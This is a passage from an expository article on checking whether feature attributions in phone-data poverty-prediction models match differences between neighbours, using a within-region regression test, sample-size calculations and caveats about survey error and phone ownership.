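Still, the models capture more than where people live, since in all four countries they predicted assets substantially better than a simple alternative based on the respondent's place of residence. The earlier Togo study also found an advantage over selecting people by location. The government wanted to reach the poorest 29% of subscribers in the country's 100 poorest cantons, which are small administrative areas. Selecting people by their phone-based scores reached 47% of them, compared with 39% for selecting everyone in the poorest prefectures first and 30% for choosing at random.

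### Overlapping features

The four-country study also trained models on one type of phone data at a time. Models that used only calls had correlations of 0.11 to 0.52 with the asset index, and models that used only measures of mobility, such as how far a subscriber travels, had correlations of 0.05 to 0.52. Models that used all the types of data together had correlations of 0.14 to 0.59 in the same experiment. Models that used only mobile money or only airtime top-ups did worse, with correlations no higher than 0.33.

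If the highest figure in each range comes from Togo, as seems likely, calls alone explain about 27% of the variation in assets there, mobility alone another 27%, and all the data together 35%. The first two shares add up to 54%, so at least 19 points must be information that calls and mobility have in common. (This arithmetic is exact only for linear models.)

Equally accurate models can divide the credit for those 19 points differently, as with incoming and outgoing texts in Senegal. Individual outcomes can show that such models are accurate, but not which division is true. Adding up the attributions of overlapping features helps less here, because calls and mobility are different enough that a reader may want them separate.

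### The within-region test

With linked outcomes, an analyst can ask whether the attributions match the differences between people in the same region. For each respondent, take the outcome minus the average outcome of respondents in the region, and do the same for each feature's attributions. Then regress the first on the second:

$$Y_{ig}-\bar Y_g=\sum_{j=1}^{d}c_j\,(\phi_{ij}-\bar\phi_{gj})+e_{ig}.$$

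This is the Shapley regression that Joseph proposed, with regional averages subtracted. The subtraction removes all differences between regions, the only differences that the attribution regression on regional averages uses. A coefficient of 1 means that if two subscribers in the same region have attributions for a feature that differ by 4 points, and their other attributions are equal, their outcomes differ by 4 points on average.

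In a linear model, the national average of the feature cancels out, so the choice between a national and a regional baseline makes no difference. The coefficient is

$$c_j=\frac{b^W_j}{b_j},$$

where $b_j$ is the model's coefficient and $b^W_j$ is the coefficient from regressing individual outcomes on all the features within regions.

The earlier example with three regions has a within-region slope of 2 and a between-region slope of −1. The two tests give nearly opposite verdicts on its models:

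| Model | Coefficient for $x$ on regional averages | Coefficient for $x$ within regions |
|---|---|---|
| Slope 2 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Slope −1, fitted to regional averages | 1 | −2 |
| Slope −8/11, trained by label assignment | 1.375 | −2.75 |
| Slope −2/11, trained on individual outcomes | 5.5 | −11 |
| True model, with $x$ and its regional average | Not determined | 1 |

The model that matched regional truth perfectly now gets −2. Its attributions rank neighbours in the wrong order and halve the difference between them.

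The fourth model also fails, although it was trained on individual outcomes. It has no information about regions, so its single slope mixes differences within regions with differences between them. Training on linked data therefore doesn't guarantee that attributions are right about neighbours, and the test is worth running even on models trained on a linked survey.

For the true model, the two tests together determine both coefficients, which neither test could do alone. The regional average of $x$ is the same for everyone in a region, so its attribution drops out of the within-region test, which gives $c_1=1$ for the unit's own $x$. Substituting this into the regional regression's condition, $-4c_1+6c_2=2$, gives $c_2=1$, so both attributions are correct. A ministry with true regional outcomes and a linked survey could combine the two tests in the same way, without needing outcomes for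 areas that cut across the existing borders.

The test must use respondents whose data were not used to train the model. If the model was trained only on regional figures, the analyst can use every respondent. Otherwise the analyst has to split the sample. Joseph's rule limits the test sample to $m^{2\xi}$, where $m$ is the number of training cases and $\xi$ measures how fast the model's error falls as $m$ grows. With 4,000 training cases and $\xi=0.4$, the limit is about 760. The rule is meant for inference about the relationship the model is trained to learn. An analyst who only wants to know how well one finished model's attributions match outcomes can treat the model as fixed and use a larger test sample.

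### How many respondents

A good first step is to test the total, by correlating respondents' departures from the regional average outcome with the departures of their predictions. The standard error of a correlation $r$ from $n$ independent respondents is roughly

$$\frac{1-r^2}{\sqrt n}.$$

If the correlation is 0.35, close to the rural figures above, 400 respondents give a standard error of $0.88/20\approx0.04$. The 95% interval runs from about 0.26 to 0.44, enough to show that the model can tell neighbours apart to some extent. Such a sample would cost under $6,000 at the Rwandan survey's cost per respondent.

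Separate coefficients for features need far more data. When the true coefficient is 1, its standard error is about

$$\frac{\sqrt{1-r_j^2}}{r_j\sqrt n},$$

where $r_j$ is the correlation between the outcome and feature $j$'s attributions within regions, after accounting for the other attributions. For the total, with $r=0.35$ and 400 respondents, this is 0.13. For a feature with $r_j=0.1$, it is 0.5, so the 95% interval would run from about 0 to 2. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take nearly 10,000 respondents, more than any of the four countries had. In practice, an analyst could test a few groups of features, but not 2,000 features one by one.

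Clustering reduces the information in a sample, as in the Senegalese literacy survey. The Togolese survey chose 540 small areas and interviewed 12 households in each. Households in the same village resemble one another even after the analyst subtracts the prefecture average. If this makes 400 respondents only as informative as 200 independent ones, the standard error of the correlation rises from 0.04 to 0.06.

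Smaller regions make the comparison between neighbours stricter but use up more of the data, because the analyst must estimate an average for each region. Togo's 4,171 matched households average about 104 per prefecture but only 10 or 11 per canton. If a region has only one respondent, that person's departure from the regional average is always zero, so they add nothing to the comparison.

With the roughly 76,000 linked respondents of the Bangladesh study, the standard error for the feature with $r_j=0.1$ would be below 0.04. However, that survey recorded income, which may be a poor outcome to use because its correlation with the predictions was never above 0.03 in the four-country study.

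### Errors in the survey

Survey answers measure living standards imperfectly. Random error in them, like random error in regional truth, lowers the correlation without biasing the coefficients. If 40% of the within-region variation in a wealth index is noise, a model with a true correlation of 0.45 will appear to have a correlation of 0.35.

Errors in matching people to phones bias the coefficients. The Togolese household survey did not record which household member owned the phone. In Afghanistan, the researchers interviewed the main woman of the household about its assets and spending, but the phone usually belonged to a man. If a fifth of the phones belonged to people whose calling habits had nothing to do with the household's wealth, a coefficient of 1 would fall to about 0.8, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that the model gives the feature too much weight.

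The choice of outcome also matters. The Afghan households' asset index had a correlation of only 0.37 with their consumption, so attributions that are right about one could easily be wrong about the other. In a 2020 phone survey in Togo, the asset index depended mostly on whether a household had a toilet, a radio and a motorcycle. Blumenstock and colleagues had found in Rwanda that mobility features predicted motorcycle ownership well. Mobility could therefore pass the within-region test against such an index because motorcycle owners travel more, even if it were a poor predictor of how much food a household can afford.

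### People without phones

The test covers only people who have a phone, use it and agree to the matching. In Togo's 2018–2019 survey, 65% of adults owned a phone, but only 33% of rural women did. Households that gave a phone number consumed $2.56 per person a day on average, compared with $1.75 for the others. Among households that gave a number, those that matched the records were also better off than the rest.

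In Rwanda, Blumenstock and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 across districts whether they compared their predictions with all surveyed households or only with those that owned a phone. They attribute this to similar patterns of phone ownership across regions. Phone owners may still differ from their neighbours without phones.

Selection can also change how calling relates to wealth among phone owners. A poor person may buy a phone only if work requires a lot of calls, while a richer person may own one and hardly use it. Frequent calling would then be less closely related to wealth among owners than it would be if everyone had a phone. The within-region test would describe the owners correctly, but applying its result to the whole population would require another assumption.

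In a payment programme, the rule for people without phones can matter more than the model. In the Afghan study, Aiken and colleagues simulated a programme for the very poorest households. Phone-based selection was about as accurate as selection by assets or consumption if households without phones were selected first. If they were selected last, it was only slightly better than choosing at random. No attribution could have explained why those households were excluded, because they had no phone records and no score.

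### Association and cause

Subtracting regional averages removes confounding by region, but not confounding among individuals in the same region. For example, a subscriber with a brother in France may call abroad often and also receive money from him, while neighbours without relatives abroad do neither. Calls abroad could then have a coefficient of exactly 1 in the within-region test, even though calling strangers in France would not make a subscriber richer.

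A randomised trial in Togo shows that a model can predict who is poor but fail to detect a change in their circumstances. *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2023) reports the trial, which randomly assigned 27,673 poor rural subscribers to receive five monthly payments of about $14 straight away and another 21,410 to receive their money later. Phone interviews with 9,511 of them, before the second group had been paid, found that the payments had small but clear benefits, raising food security by 0.06 standard deviations and mental health by 0.07.

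The researchers then replaced the survey answers with predictions from phone records. These predictions gave considerably different estimates of the programme's effects, even though models of the same kind predicted a standard poverty score about as well as in earlier studies. The models' poor predictions of food security and mental health, the participants' similar levels of poverty, and the small size of the effects probably all contributed. The trial shows that a model's accuracy in comparing people at one time is weak evidence about what happens when their circumstances change. Because of these other factors, it doesn't prove that extra money leaves phone use unchanged.
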